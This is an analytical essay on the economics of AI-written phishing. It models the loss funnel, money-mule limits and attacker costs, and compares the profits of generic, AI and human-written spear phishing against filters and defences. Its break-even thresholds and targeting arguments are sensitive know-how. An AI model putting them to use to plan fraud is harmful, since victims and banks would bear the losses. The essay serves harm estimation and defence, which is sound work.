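After someone clicks a link in an email that imitates a bank, several more steps have to succeed before they lose money. The fake login page has to open, but the browser may recognise the site and show a warning instead. The victim has to type in a password. If the bank also requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to the customer's phone, the attacker needs that too. Then the attacker has to use the account before anyone locks it, move the money out, and stop the bank from taking it back.

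The chance of a loss is the product of the chances of passing each step, given that the attack has passed the one before:

P(loss | click) = P(page opens | click) × P(password entered | page opens) × P(second factor passed | password entered) × P(account used | second factor passed) × P(money moved | account used) × P(money kept | money moved)

The vertical bar means "given". The condition matters because people who have just typed a password into a fake page are probably more likely than the average customer to hand over a code too.

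All the chances in this example are assumed:

| Step | Assumed chance | Left from 10,000 clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Page opens | 80% | 8,000 |
| Password entered | 35% | 2,800 |
| Second factor passed | 30% | 840 |
| Account used | 25% | 210 |
| Money moved | 40% | 84 |
| Money kept | 50% | 42 |

The conversion rate here is 0.42%. Suppose AI writes a better email and the clicks double to 20,000. If all the later chances stay the same, losses double too, to 84. But the extra clickers could be more cautious people who notice something wrong at the login page. If they convert half as often as the others, losses rise only to 63.

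A later step may also have a fixed capacity. If the gang can move money out of only 84 accounts a month, doubling the clicks gives it 420 accounts to choose from instead of 210, but it still robs only 84. The harm could rise somewhat, because the gang can pick the richest accounts from a larger pool.

AI may also help with some later steps. According to BACS, the Swiss federal cybersecurity office, a phishing page can filter for likely victims, since people who enter personal data are much more likely to accept a call from someone posing as the bank's fraud team and let the caller into their account. AI could let attackers make more of these calls. Attackers may not need AI to get codes sent by text message. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) notes that some ready-made phishing software can already intercept them in real time.

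### Stolen passwords and scarce money mules

Herley argues in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that a thief who gains access to an account does not necessarily gain the money in it. Banks can reverse most transfers once someone discovers the fraud.

Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, explain why banks can't let someone with only a password send money irreversibly and without a trace. US rules limit a consumer's liability for fraudulent electronic transfers to $50, and most banks refund the full amount. If banks allowed such transfers, any customer could move their savings to a secret account, report a theft and collect a refund.

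Thieves use money mules, people who receive stolen money in their own accounts and pass it on by a method that banks can't reverse. Many mules think they have a real job. In Florêncio and Herley's example, a thief sends $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule, who keeps $900 as commission and wires $8,100 to the thief. When the bank discovers the fraud, it refunds the victim and takes the $9,000 back from the mule. The victim loses nothing, and the mule loses the $8,100 that the thief gained. If the mule can't pay, a bank bears the loss.

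A mule is useful for only one or two transfers before the transfers start to bounce, so criminals constantly need new mules. Florêncio and Herley cite an estimate by Cisco, a technology company, that stolen credentials could outnumber the available mules by as much as 10,000 to 1. Criminals also offered to sell bank accounts worth an estimated $5.3 billion for $163 million, about 3% of their value, which suggests that the accounts are hard to empty. These were only asking prices, though, and Florêncio and Herley knew of no published report of an actual sale.

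If the supply of money mules limits theft, AI that steals more passwords adds little to it. AI that recruits mules could add much more. Recruitment is also deception, usually involving a fake job offer, but none of the phishing trials tested AI's effect on it.

Florêncio and Herley limited their argument to the bank accounts of US consumers. *On Money Mules and Credential Theft* (jabenninghoff, 2012) records an objection from the cybercrime journalist Brian Krebs that the main victims are small and mid-size businesses, which have to bear the losses themselves. But banks often recover much of a business's money. Criminals took about $5 million in five thefts from organisations that Florêncio and Herley list, and banks blocked or reversed about $4 million of it. Those cases came from Krebs's reporting, so they may not be typical.

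The argument is weakest when victims move the money themselves. In romance-baiting, the victim sends cryptocurrency to a fake platform, so the gang doesn't need a mule to make the payment irreversible.

Mules still matter when a deceived clerk or home buyer sends a bank transfer. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes a home buyer in Missouri who wired more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account. The account's owner was a victim of another scam, and the criminals had told the owner to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. The FBI had the money frozen. A month later, a city government in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account, and the city's bank was able to recall the transfer because the account had already been flagged.

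Across 3,900 such cases in 2025, banks froze $679 million, or 58%, of the $1.16 billion that criminals tried to steal. This share is probably higher than the recovery rate for all fraud, because a freeze only works if someone reports the transfer quickly.

### Measured conversion rates

Some of the earliest good data come from 2008, when researchers infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. They changed the links in some of the spam to point to harmless copies of the criminals' websites. One campaign, which advertised a pharmacy, targeted almost 348 million addresses and brought 10,522 visitors, of whom 28 (0.27%) tried to buy something. Two others invited people to download a program, supposedly to view an electronic postcard or a joke. Of their 6,548 visitors, 541 (8.3%) ran the program.

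The conversion rate was about 30 times as high when visitors only had to run a file as when they had to pay. Neither rate measures theft, because the researchers stopped the purchases at the checkout and their program did no damage. Both rates also come from bulk spam sent in 2008, which was very different from a personalised email.

Oest and colleagues came closer to measuring losses. They worked with a large financial company whose customers were frequent targets of phishing. Many fake pages load images from the real company's website, or send victims there afterwards, so the company could recognise some visitors as its customers. In the year from October 2018, 7.42% of these customers then had a fraudulent transaction on their account, on average about five days after the visit.

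Oest and colleagues call this a lower bound because they could not follow visitors whom the company didn't recognise. It is a lower bound on the number of victims, but the rate per click could be lower than 7.42%, because many of the unrecognised visitors may have had no account to rob. Some of the customers would also have suffered fraud without visiting the page, and a comparison with similar customers who never visited such a page would have shown how many. But the company was protecting accounts during the study, which would have reduced the fraud. Some of the transactions may also have been reversed later.

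A more recent figure comes from Magic Cat, a program that its developer rents out for phishing by text message. Reporters at the Norwegian broadcaster NRK (2026) posed as a new fraudster, joined criminals' chat groups and took the program apart. According to heise online's *Phishing network around "Darcula" exposed for scam text messages*, the messages brought 13 million clicks in seven months of 2023 and 2024, and 884,000 people entered their card details. That is 6.8% of the clicks. The share that ended in theft was probably lower, because the criminals still had to charge the cards, which they did with payment terminals, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Darcula Phishing as a Service Operation Snares 800,000+ Victims* reports.

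People who click in workplace phishing tests are much more likely to go on to submit information than people who click on card-fraud texts. Campus Technology's *Phishing Report Emphasizes Importance of Building a Security Culture* (2026) gives results from Fortra, a security company, for 14 million recipients of simulated phishing messages. Of these, 5.42% clicked and 1.99% submitted a password, which is 37% of those who clicked. Employees may be more willing to type a work password than a card number, and browsers are less likely to block an employer's test page. Applying this 37% rate to card fraud by text message could overstate the number of victims about fivefold.

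### Marketing rates as a substitute

Heiding and colleagues needed a conversion rate to estimate the profits from phishing. Citing a lack of credible estimates, they used three marketing rates: 0.6% for real estate, 2.35% as the median across industries, and 7.9% for food and drink. They acknowledged that the rates for crime might differ.

Online shopping conversion rates are poor substitutes for the rate at which phishing clicks lead to losses. A shopper who converts has knowingly paid, and the sale is nearly complete. A phishing victim doesn't intend to pay anyone, and after getting the password the attacker still has to pass the second factor, empty the account and keep the money. We can't infer how hard those steps are from the difference in conversion rates between selling houses and selling food. The measured rates are in roughly the same range, except for pharmacy spam and postcard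 spam, which fall outside it at opposite ends, but they count different things.

Heiding and colleagues also used the same conversion rate for every kind of email, so the AI's advantage over adapted spam is as large in revenue per email as in clicks. But crude spam may attract only very trusting people, who then lose money, while a convincing email also attracts careful people who stop at the login page. Conversion could instead be higher for personal emails if they create trust that lasts beyond the click. Researchers could test this by sending both kinds of email, linking them to the same harmless login page, and recording whether people enter a password but not the password itself.

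### Counting passwords and reports

*Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing* (Townsend, September 2026) reports on an analysis of simulated phishing attacks by Pistachio, a company that sells phishing training. Pistachio favoured measuring password leaks and reports of suspicious emails, not just clicks. According to its own report, *A Year of Phishing Behaviour in SMB and Mid-Market Organisations*, the company sent 2,473,158 simulations to 1,288 organisations, but drew its findings from the 648 organisations with a full year of data, which had 123,692 users. The findings about change over time rest on 354,962 simulations (Pogorelec, 2026, *Companies may be measuring phishing resilience the wrong way*), about 14% of the total sent.

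On their first test, 1.57% of users gave away their login details. Clicks and leaked logins both peaked after about six months, when the tests were hardest and most frequent. By 12 months, clicks had fallen 27% from that peak and leaked logins 41%. Users who clicked were therefore about 19% less likely to give away their login details than at the peak, an improvement that the click rate alone wouldn't show.

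The evidence on reporting is weaker. Reports per click rose from 1.3 at three months to 1.8 at 12 months, which Pistachio describes as a shift towards vigilance. But reports fell by 19% after peaking at six months, and the ratio kept rising only because clicks fell faster. People also received fewer tests at 12 months (2.8 each, compared with 3.5 at six months). Unless Pistachio's figures are per test, this could explain all of the fall in reports and most of the fall in clicks. The groups at each stage also contained different people, so the figures don't show how any one person changed.

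Reporting still belongs in an estimate of harm, because one report can protect many people. Security staff can delete the same email from other inboxes and reset the passwords of anyone who fell for it. Oest and colleagues found an average gap of five days between a visit to a phishing page and a fraudulent transaction, which would often leave time for this. Attackers could weaken this defence by using AI to write a different email to each recipient, which would make the other emails harder to find.

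### Why average losses mislead

An estimate of harm also needs the loss per success. The FBI's figures for 2025 give these averages:

| Type of crime | Complaints | Average loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $1,127 |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | $24,600 |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 23,159 | $40,100 |
| Tech support fraud | 47,794 | $44,700 |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $118,500 |
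| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $123,000 |

The average loss per complaint is 109 times as high for business email compromise as for phishing. But many people who report phishing have probably lost nothing, and a phishing email that leads to a fake invoice may appear under business email compromise instead. The phishing average of $1,127 could therefore be far below the average loss from successful phishing attacks.

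An accurate average can be badly misleading when a few cases account for most of the losses. Suppose 99 people lose $500 each and one company loses $5 million. The average loss is about $50,500, although nobody lost close to that amount. Now suppose AI doubles the number of small thefts and has no effect on the large one. Multiplying the 99 extra victims by the average loss gives about $5 million of added harm, but the true figure is $49,500, about a hundredth as much. If AI instead helped criminals find one more company like the first, the same method would put the added harm at about $50,500 and miss 99% of the $5 million actually lost.

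An estimate should therefore use separate conversion rates and loss amounts for small and large thefts. Whoever makes the estimate should also check what the loss figures include. In the FBI's data, ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays, cost victims about $9,000 per complaint. The FBI warns that this figure is artificially low because it usually leaves out lost business, staff time and repairs, and some victims report no amount.

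### When one login is enough

The shortage of mules doesn't protect against attackers who want something other than money. Herley himself makes this exception, because an attacker who wants a file or control of a server has often succeeded once they gain access. Heiding and colleagues give the example of John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign, whom attackers targeted with spear phishing to cause disruption rather than to make money.

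An attacker who wants to enter a company's network may also need only one of its employees. If each of n employees independently has a chance p of letting the attacker in, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose an attacker needs to get into only one account at a company with 500 employees, and 1.57% of them would give away a password, as in Pistachio's first tests. Without a second login factor, the attacker has a more than 99.9% chance of breaking in, so a more persuasive email can barely increase it. If a second factor stops 90% of the stolen passwords (an assumed value), the chance of a break-in falls to 54%. An AI that doubled the number of passwords given away would then raise it to 79%.

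Better lures add the most to this kind of attack when the attacker doesn't already have an easy way in. For example, the company may have strong login protection, or only one person may have the documents the attacker wants.

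## Attack costs and which targets become worth attacking

A spy who needs one official's documents can justify spending days deceiving that official. A fraudster who hopes for a few hundred dollars per victim can't justify spending that long on each target, because most targets yield nothing. Attacks that take less time or money can therefore make more people worth targeting.

### Why few people were worth a personal attack

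Herley starts from the condition that a criminal who wants money has to make a profit on average:

E{G} − C > 0

Here E{G} is the average gain per attack, including failed attacks. C is the cost, which includes finding victims and turning access into money. If a scam takes $2,000 from one target in 1,000, the average gain is $2, so the attacker loses money if they spend more than $2 per target.

He then divides attacks by how their total cost grows with the number of people attacked, N. In a scalable attack, doubling the number of people adds very little to the cost:

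C(2N) ≪ 2 × C(N)

Generic phishing is a scalable attack, since emailing two million people costs little more than emailing one million. The cost of a non-scalable attack is proportional to the number of targets. Herley classed spear phishing as non-scalable because somebody had to research each target. He accepted that it might succeed much more often than generic phishing, but an attacker who pays for every target can't afford to attack everyone.

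*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) argues that such an attacker needs victims of above-average value and a way to identify them. Wealth is a suitable basis for choosing victims because it is so concentrated that fewer than 2% of Americans have more than the average, and the attacker does better by ignoring everyone else.

Even among the rich, nobody can see from outside who will fall for a scam. Suppose a fraction d of the population is "viable", meaning that they would fall for the attack and yield more than it costs. The attacker can observe some feature of each person, such as a job title. When d is small, Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives approximately

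P(viable | feature) ≈ d × P(feature | viable) / P(feature | not viable)

If a fraction d of people are viable and the attacker needs a fraction T of attacks to succeed, the feature must be at least T/d times as common among viable people as among everyone else. In Herley's example, one person in 10,000 is viable and the attacker needs one success in 20 attacks, so T/d is 0.05 / 0.0001 = 500.

That is a very demanding requirement. In the mammogram figures Herley cites for comparison, a positive result is about 14.5 times as common among women with cancer as among those without. A feature that informative would raise the fraudster's chance from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 690, still far short of 1 in 20. The attacker can require stronger signs, but will then miss most of the people who would have paid. According to the published version of the article, *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, making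 profitable targets ten times rarer generally hurts the attacker by more than a factor of ten.

### When research costs cents

In the German university trial, Czybik and colleagues spent about 3 cents on each AI-written personalised email. Their human writer took seven minutes per target, which would cost $4.03 at the average US wage of $34.55 an hour. Sending adds a cent to each, bringing the totals to about 4 cents for the AI's email and $4.04 for the human's.

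These prices change Herley's example. An attacker who pays $4.04 per target and needs one success in 20 to break even earns about $81 per success. At 4 cents per target and the same $81, one success in about 2,000 is enough, and T/d falls from 500 to about 5. If the AI's emails work on fewer than half as many people, as they did in Germany, T/d is about 12. A feature as informative as a mammogram would now be good enough for choosing targets.

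*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a dog's name, which might open an occasional bank account but would cost far more to find out for a million people than it is worth. Five minutes of human research per person would cost about $2.9 million at the US wage. An automated search at 3 cents per person would cost $30,000, which may still be more than the names are worth.

AI spear phishing could still count as non-scalable by Herley's definition, because attacking twice as many targets takes twice as much computing. But building the tool may account for most of the cost. If building it costs $16,120, as Heiding and colleagues estimate, attacking 10,000 people costs $16,520 in total and attacking 20,000 costs $16,920, only 2.4% more. When a person writes the messages, the total doubles from about $40,000 to $81,000.

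In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) expect language models to make tailored attacks cheap across cybercrime. In one test, they had models search half a million emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company. A model found over 600 passwords, twice as many as a conventional tool, but cost roughly $60 to $100 to run, compared with $1.50 for the tool. They calculated that the extra cost was worth paying if each password was worth more than 40 cents.

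The same approach could help an attacker choose victims, since a model that can read a stolen mailbox can search it for the person who approves payments. The model doesn't need to be very reliable. Carlini and colleagues point out that if hallucinations cause 10% of attempts to fail, the attacker loses only 10% of the value.

Cheap mistakes also weaken Herley's proposed defence of creating phantom targets to waste attackers' effort, because an AI attacker loses only 4 cents on each fake employee. Phantom targets could still be useful later in a scam, if they keep a human scammer talking for an hour.

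### Testing a model of phishing profits

Heiding and colleagues used the click rates from their 101-person experiment to estimate what an attacker could earn. Their model amounts to

profit per hour = (p × q × m − C) / t − w

where p is the click rate, q the conversion rate, m the money from each success, C the cost of sending and computing per email, t the human hours per email, and w the hourly wage the attacker gives up. They set m at $136 and used two wages, $34.55 for the United States and $5.47 for Russia.

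At the model's middle conversion rate of 2.35%, an expert's email brings in 0.542 × 0.0235 × $136 = $1.73. In the model, each email takes an expert 30 minutes, so the expert earns about $3.44 an hour after sending costs, $31 less than the US hourly wage. An AI email brings in almost the same amount but takes only one minute of human time, so an hour's work produces 60 emails and earns about $100, or $66 more than the wage.

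The AI's advantage therefore comes entirely from the assumed times, and the expert's time is wrong for this experiment. The experts wrote one email for a group of about 25 people. If we divide the 30 minutes among 25 recipients, each takes 1.2 minutes, and the expert's profit rises from −$31 to +$52 an hour. These are the profits per hour at the US wage:

| Conversion rate | Expert, 30 minutes per target | Expert, 30 minutes per 25 targets | AI, 1 minute per target |
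|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | −$34 | −$13 | −$11 |
| 2.35% | −$31 | +$52 | +$66 |
| 7.9% | −$23 | +$256 | +$310 |

The cost estimate for the adapted spam has the same problem. The model counts 15 minutes of work for every copy, and the researchers conclude that this kind of phishing is never profitable. But a spammer who spends 15 minutes on a template can send it to thousands of people.

AI may still do better at scale because, as Heiding and colleagues acknowledge, a shared email is unlikely to work on more varied groups. An attacker would have to write a new email for each kind of recipient. The comparison depends on how many people one email can suit without losing clicks. At the middle conversion rate, an expert earns more than the US wage once each email serves 11 people, and more than the AI once it serves 30. One email could easily suit 30 people in the same profession, but might not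 suit 30 unrelated people.

The AI's hourly profit is just as sensitive to the one minute of human time assumed per email. A person needed about that long to check an email, but the fully automated emails went out unchecked. At ten seconds per email, the AI's profit would be about $570 an hour instead of $66. As the human time approaches zero, profit per hour grows without limit and stops being a useful measure. Profit per target is more informative because it still includes the computing costs and the money each email brings in.

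Heiding and colleagues claim that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable. The closest match in their results is a ratio of hourly earnings. With the highest conversion rate and the Russian wage, the AI earns $339 an hour and the expert $6, a ratio of about 55. From the same 1,000 targets, the AI would earn about $5,600 and the expert about $3,100, before the cost of building the tool. The hourly gap is larger because the expert takes much longer. If each expert email goes to 25 people, the hourly ratio falls to 1.2.

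The researchers estimate that building the tool also takes 260 hours of work at $62 an hour, for a total of $16,120. At the Russian wage, the AI attacker would have to target 2,859 people to recover this at the highest conversion rate, 10,213 at the middle one and 54,123 at the lowest. The researchers say that AI overtakes the experts at around 5,000 targets, though their published inputs give about 6,200. If the experts use the same email for several targets, AI might never overtake them. An expert email shared by 25 people costs about 12 cents per target at the Russian wage, while the AI's costs 14 cents, including a minute of human time.

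The $136 figure is also doubtful. It matches the average loss per phishing victim in the FBI's 2021 data, as reported by Comparitech, a consumer technology website. Victims' losses can be more than attackers receive. If the average includes people who reported phishing but lost nothing, multiplying it by a conversion rate counts some failures twice. Half an hour's wages would also matter little to an attacker hoping for a six-figure payment from business email compromise.

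### Three ways to attack the same university

The German trial allows a better comparison, because its human writer wrote to each person and the researchers recorded the time. Czybik and colleagues didn't model profits, so what follows is a new calculation. It combines their click rates per delivered email with the costs above:

| Method | Click rate | Cost per target | Cost per click |
|---|---|---|---|
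| Generic, human-written | 4.1% | $0.01 | $0.24 |
| Personalised, AI | 10.4% | $0.04 | $0.39 |
| Personalised, human | 24.2% | $4.04 | $16.67 |

The cost per click is the cost per target divided by the click rate. Generic phishing has the cheapest clicks, but that doesn't make it the best choice, because it also gets the fewest from a given list of people. If v is the expected revenue from one click, after any later costs of getting the money,

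profit per target = click rate × v − cost per target

Two methods earn the same when v equals the difference in their costs divided by the difference in their click rates. For generic and human-written personalised emails, that is

v = ($4.04 − $0.01) / (0.242 − 0.041) ≈ $20

Without AI, generic phishing is therefore more profitable when a click is worth less than about $20, and human spear phishing is more profitable above that. With AI as a third option, generic phishing is the most profitable when a click is worth less than 48 cents, AI is the most profitable between 48 cents and about $29, and human spear phishing is the most profitable above that. Using clicks per email sent instead of delivered changes the $20 and $29 thresholds by less than a dollar.

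This table gives the profit per target, and what the attacker gains from having AI as an extra option:

| Revenue per click | Generic | AI | Human | Gain from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.03 | $0.06 | −$3.80 | $0.03 |
| $5 | $0.20 | $0.48 | −$2.83 | $0.28 |
| $10 | $0.40 | $1.00 | −$1.62 | $0.60 |
| $20 | $0.81 | $2.04 | $0.81 | $1.22 |
| $25 | $1.02 | $2.56 | $2.02 | $0.54 |
| $40 | $1.64 | $4.11 | $5.66 | none |

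The gain is greatest near $20, where the attacker has no good alternative. Generic phishing loses too many valuable targets, and a skilled writer costs nearly as much as the extra clicks bring in. Above $29, an attacker who can hire such a writer gains nothing from this AI system.

The value of a real click is very uncertain. Under the middle assumptions of Heiding and colleagues, a click is worth $3.20 (2.35% of $136) and the gain from AI is about 17 cents per target. Combining their highest conversion rate with the FBI's 2025 average of $1,127 per phishing complaint would give $89 per click and no gain from AI.

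AI can also raise the attacker's profit while reducing harm. When a click is worth $25 to the attacker, switching from a human writer to AI earns 54 cents more per target, but the click rate falls from 24.2% to 10.4%. If the attacker targets the same people and the same share of clicks produce victims, AI cuts the number of victims by more than half. Harm rises only if the attacker uses the saving to reach at least 2.3 times as many people. When a click is worth less than $20, AI replaces generic emails and produces about 2.5 times as many clicks from the same list.

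### How the thresholds move

Each row below changes one input and leaves the others alone:

| Change | Human beats generic above | Human beats AI above | Largest gain from AI per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20 | $29 | $1.22 |
| Wage of $5.47 an hour | $3.17 | $4.39 | $0.17 |
| AI click rate of 15% | $20 | $43 | $2.15 |
| AI click rate of 24.2% | $20 | never | $4.00 |
| Human click rate of 16% | $34 | $71 | $2.10 |
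| Human click rate of 33% | $14 | $18 | $0.84 |
| Generic click rate of 4.9% | $21 | $29 | $1.11 |
| Generic click rate of 6.8% | $23 | $29 | $0.80 |

The estimated gain from AI depends most on the human writer's wage. At $5.47 an hour, a personal email costs 65 cents, and the largest gain falls by a factor of seven. The gain would be smaller still where traffickers force people to write for almost nothing. This fits what scam-compound insiders told Gressel and colleagues, that labour is cheaper than AI. These figures assume that the lower wage buys the same skill, but someone with the expertise of the German trial's writer may be hard to hire even at $34.55 an hour.

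Improving the AI's click rate would now raise the $29 threshold far more than cutting its cost would. Making the searching and writing free would add about 20 cents, while raising the click rate from 10.4% to 15% would add $14. An AI that matched the human's 24.2% would be the better choice at any value, saving $4 per target wherever the attacker would otherwise have paid a writer. The trial's small open models are well behind the best systems of late 2026, so the higher click rates are at least as relevant as the measured one.

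The human click rates of 16% and 33% are the ends of the 95% confidence interval from the trial's 99 delivered emails. Because of that uncertainty alone, the point at which a human beats the AI could be anywhere from $18 to $71.

The last two rows use the generic click rates among people with public information, because only they could have received a personalised email. The 6.8% rate is for the AI's survey invitation, which a person could also have thought of. With the better template, AI personalisation gains the attacker at most 80 cents per target. The AI's personalised emails would add nothing if a template's click rate were above 10.4%. The vacation-policy notice at UC San Diego Health far exceeded that rate.

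These figures leave out the $16,120 cost of building the tool. At $20 per click, an attacker makes $1.22 per target and would recover that cost after about 13,000 targets. At $3.20 per click, the attacker makes 17 cents per target and would need about 95,000. The German university had only 4,010 employees with public information, so building a tool just to attack it would lose money. But attackers can reuse a tool or rent it to others, as the developer of Magic Cat does, and AI coding agents have made software cheaper to write. If building the tool takes 10 hours instead of 260, the attacker recovers the cost after about 500 targets at $20 per click, or 3,600 at $3.20.

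### When targets, money or skilled labour run short

The best method also depends on what the attacker is short of. Suppose only 50 clerks can approve large payments, and a click from one of them is worth $1,000. Human-written emails would get about 12 clicks for $202, AI-written emails about five for $2, and a generic email about two for 50 cents. The attacker would earn about $11,900 with the human writer and $5,200 with AI. With so few targets, saving $200 by using AI matters far less than losing seven clicks worth about $7,000.

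With $400 and plenty of addresses, an attacker could have a human write to 99 people and get 24 clicks, or have AI write to 10,000 and get about 1,040. Generic phishing would get about 1,650 clicks if the attacker had 40,000 addresses. With only 10,000, it would get about 410 and leave $300 unspent. AI personalisation is therefore most useful to an attacker who has too many targets for a human writer to cover but too few for generic phishing to get more clicks.

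A gang can also run out of skilled labour before it runs out of money. At seven minutes per target, one writer can handle about 340 targets in a 40-hour week. If a click is worth $40, a human-written email is the best choice for each target, but a gang with 10,000 targets and one writer would have to send the other 9,660 a generic email. Sending them AI-written emails instead would add about $24,000 to its profit. It would also add victims, because the AI emails would replace generic ones while the writer kept working.

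An attacker with no access to a skilled writer gains from AI at any value above 48 cents. For the 50 clerks, that attacker would be choosing between two clicks from a template and five from AI. An estimate based on the $29 threshold would leave out this gain, so anyone making the estimate needs to know how many attackers could actually get a skilled writer.

### Which targets AI adds

In the German example, AI greatly widens the set of people worth sending a personal email. A personal email written by a human loses money unless a click is worth at least $16.67, while one written by AI breaks even at 39 cents. But AI doesn't make anyone newly worth attacking, because a generic email is already profitable at 24 cents. For people whose clicks are worth between 39 cents and $16.67, AI changes the kind of email they get, so the added harm to them comes from efficacy uplift.

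Target uplift is more likely in attacks that don't work as a template. A fake invoice, for example, may need to name a firm's real supplier and reach the person who pays it. Suppose a human needs 30 minutes to research each firm, at a cost of $17.28, and succeeds 0.2% of the time. AI does the work for 10 cents and succeeds half as often. With invented numbers of firms and one attempt on each, the profits per attempt are:

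| Size of firm | Number of firms | Gain per success | Human profit | AI profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 1,000 | $50,000 | $82.72 | $49.90 |
| Medium | 10,000 | $10,000 | $2.72 | $9.90 |
| Small | 100,000 | $2,000 | −$13.28 | $1.90 |

Without AI, attackers go after the large and medium firms. On average, they succeed against 2 large firms and 20 medium ones, and take $300,000. With AI, they still use people against the large firms, because that pays better. They switch to AI for the medium firms and succeed against only 10 of them. They also start attacking the small firms and succeed against 100. The number of victims rises from 22 to 112.

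If victims lose what the attackers gain, total losses rise by only a third, to $400,000. The small firms lose $200,000 that they would otherwise have kept, while the medium firms lose $100,000 less. If AI succeeded as often as the human, the medium firms would still lose $300,000 and the small firms would lose $400,000, for a total of $700,000. The marginal uplift would then be $400,000 instead of $100,000. In practice, gangs attacking the same firms would also compete for the money, which this example ignores.

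AI could also help attackers move up to richer victims. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses "target uplift" for a move from smaller victims to larger and perhaps better-defended ones, and notes that no simple equation determines it. Cheaper emails explain little of that move, since large firms were already worth a skilled person's time. It would have to come from AI giving less skilled attackers abilities they lacked, which could be tested by comparing how often they succeed against well-defended targets with and without AI.

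## Attack volume, defences and evidence from real crime

If one AI-written email earns an attacker 17 cents, a million of them would earn less than $170,000, because later emails work less well than the first. Filters start to recognise a large campaign, and some of the people it reaches have already lost their savings.

In an invented example, a fraudster has the addresses of 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 could ever fall for this kind of email. Each email that reaches one of those 1,000 has a 10% chance of succeeding, and the fraudster can rob each person only once. Filters block a growing share of the emails as the campaign gets larger. If d emails reach each person, the expected number of victims is 1,000 × (1 − 0.9ᵈ).

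| Emails sent to each person | Share delivered | Emails that reach each person | Expected victims | Victims if returns never fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 50% | 5 | 410 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 651 | 10,000 |

Sending 100 times as many emails produces only 6.5 times as many victims. Simple multiplication would give 10,000 victims, ten times the number of people who could fall for the scam.

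AI could still help this fraudster by varying the wording of the emails. If that doubled the share delivered in the last row to 20%, the number of victims would rise to 878. This would add no victims in the first row, where every email already arrives.

### Servers, domains and filters

The need to write messages never limited the volume of generic phishing. The Storm network aimed a single pharmacy campaign at almost 348 million addresses. AI makes it easy to write many different messages, but the attacker still needs servers and domains that email providers will accept mail from.

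Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) showed in *HADES Attack* that a few emails can put a sender on popular blocklists, which stops its mail from arriving. They studied how someone could get an innocent sender blocked, but a phisher who sends thousands of emails from one server also risks being blocked.

Security companies disagree about how much AI weakens blocklists. Cofense found that criminals make every attack look new while reusing the same infrastructure, according to The European's *AI-driven phishing surges 204%*. Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* describes thousands of warning signs that never recur, which makes blocklists less useful. Both could be right, since software can reword an email or change an attached file's fingerprint for almost nothing, while a new domain costs money.

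In the German university trial, where the links were harmless and the spam filter trusted the server, commercial security systems flagged only one of 3,949 emails. Czybik and colleagues note that the sender names could have exposed the campaign. Their model chose from a list of 12 senders, so each name appeared on about 276 personalised emails on average. A real security team could have blocked the remaining emails after a few reports.

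Language models do much better than that filter in laboratory tests. In the journal version of the 101-person trial, Heiding and colleagues (2026) tested five models as detectors. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, caught 97.25% of the phishing emails in the larger of two sets and flagged no legitimate ones. The models did better when asked whether an email was suspicious than when asked what its purpose was. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) describes a detector that identified 98.96% of AI-written phishing emails.

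These rates may not hold in a working inbox, where legitimate emails far outnumber phishing. Suppose an organisation receives a million legitimate emails and 1,000 phishing emails a month. A detector that catches 97.25% of the phishing emails and wrongly flags 0.5% of the legitimate ones would raise about 970 correct alarms and 5,000 false ones. Small tests can't rule out such an error rate. Even if a detector flags none of 100 legitimate emails, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3%. A Teesside University study reported 96% accuracy for one detector but used only 63 emails.

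Attackers also change their methods, which a fixed set of test emails does not reflect. The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association, collects data from security companies. Its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) describes a rise in two-step phishing, in which the first email looks like an ordinary business inquiry and the attacker sends a link only after the target replies. A filter has almost nothing to detect in the first email. AI could add more to this method than to a single mass mailing, because answering thousands of replies used to take a lot of labour.

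### Defenders with AI

Defenders can use the same models to find gaps in their filters. Cloudflare, which sells email security, says that using language models to map the emails its filters missed reduced complaints about phishing disguised as sales messages. The company's account of its own product doesn't show how quickly attackers adjusted.

Some defences use AI to waste scammers' time. *Send to which account?* (2025) tested a system that replies to scammers while posing as a victim, and its conversations averaged 12.2 turns over 10.9 days. A human scammer may need only a few minutes to write twelve messages, and an AI scammer would lose almost no time. Such a system could hurt scammers more by getting them to name a bank account for the payment, because the bank could then close it.

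AI also improves defences, so an estimate of the harm it adds depends on whether those improvements are counted. If AI helps criminals steal an extra $2 million and helps banks stop $1.5 million of theft, losses rise by $500,000. A developer deciding whether to restrict criminal use of a model needs the $2 million figure, while someone studying how AI as a whole has changed fraud needs the $500,000 figure.

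### Whether people grow wary

Repeated attacks could teach people to ignore a familiar lure. At the German university, two password-reset exercises in 2024 had click rates of 5.3% among academic staff and 7.0% among other employees. The rate for the similar email in the later trial was 4.1%. Czybik and colleagues suggest that awareness may have improved, but also that more people may have been on holiday or had inactive accounts.

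Some people don't become wary after being deceived. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism* cites a study in which people who had fallen for earlier campaigns were two to three times as susceptible to AI-written phishing, even after training. This is probably because they were easier to deceive from the start, not because being caught made them more trusting. Criminals exploit this, and the FBI warns that they target victims of investment fraud with fake services that promise to recover their money.

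### Phishing as a tragedy of the commons

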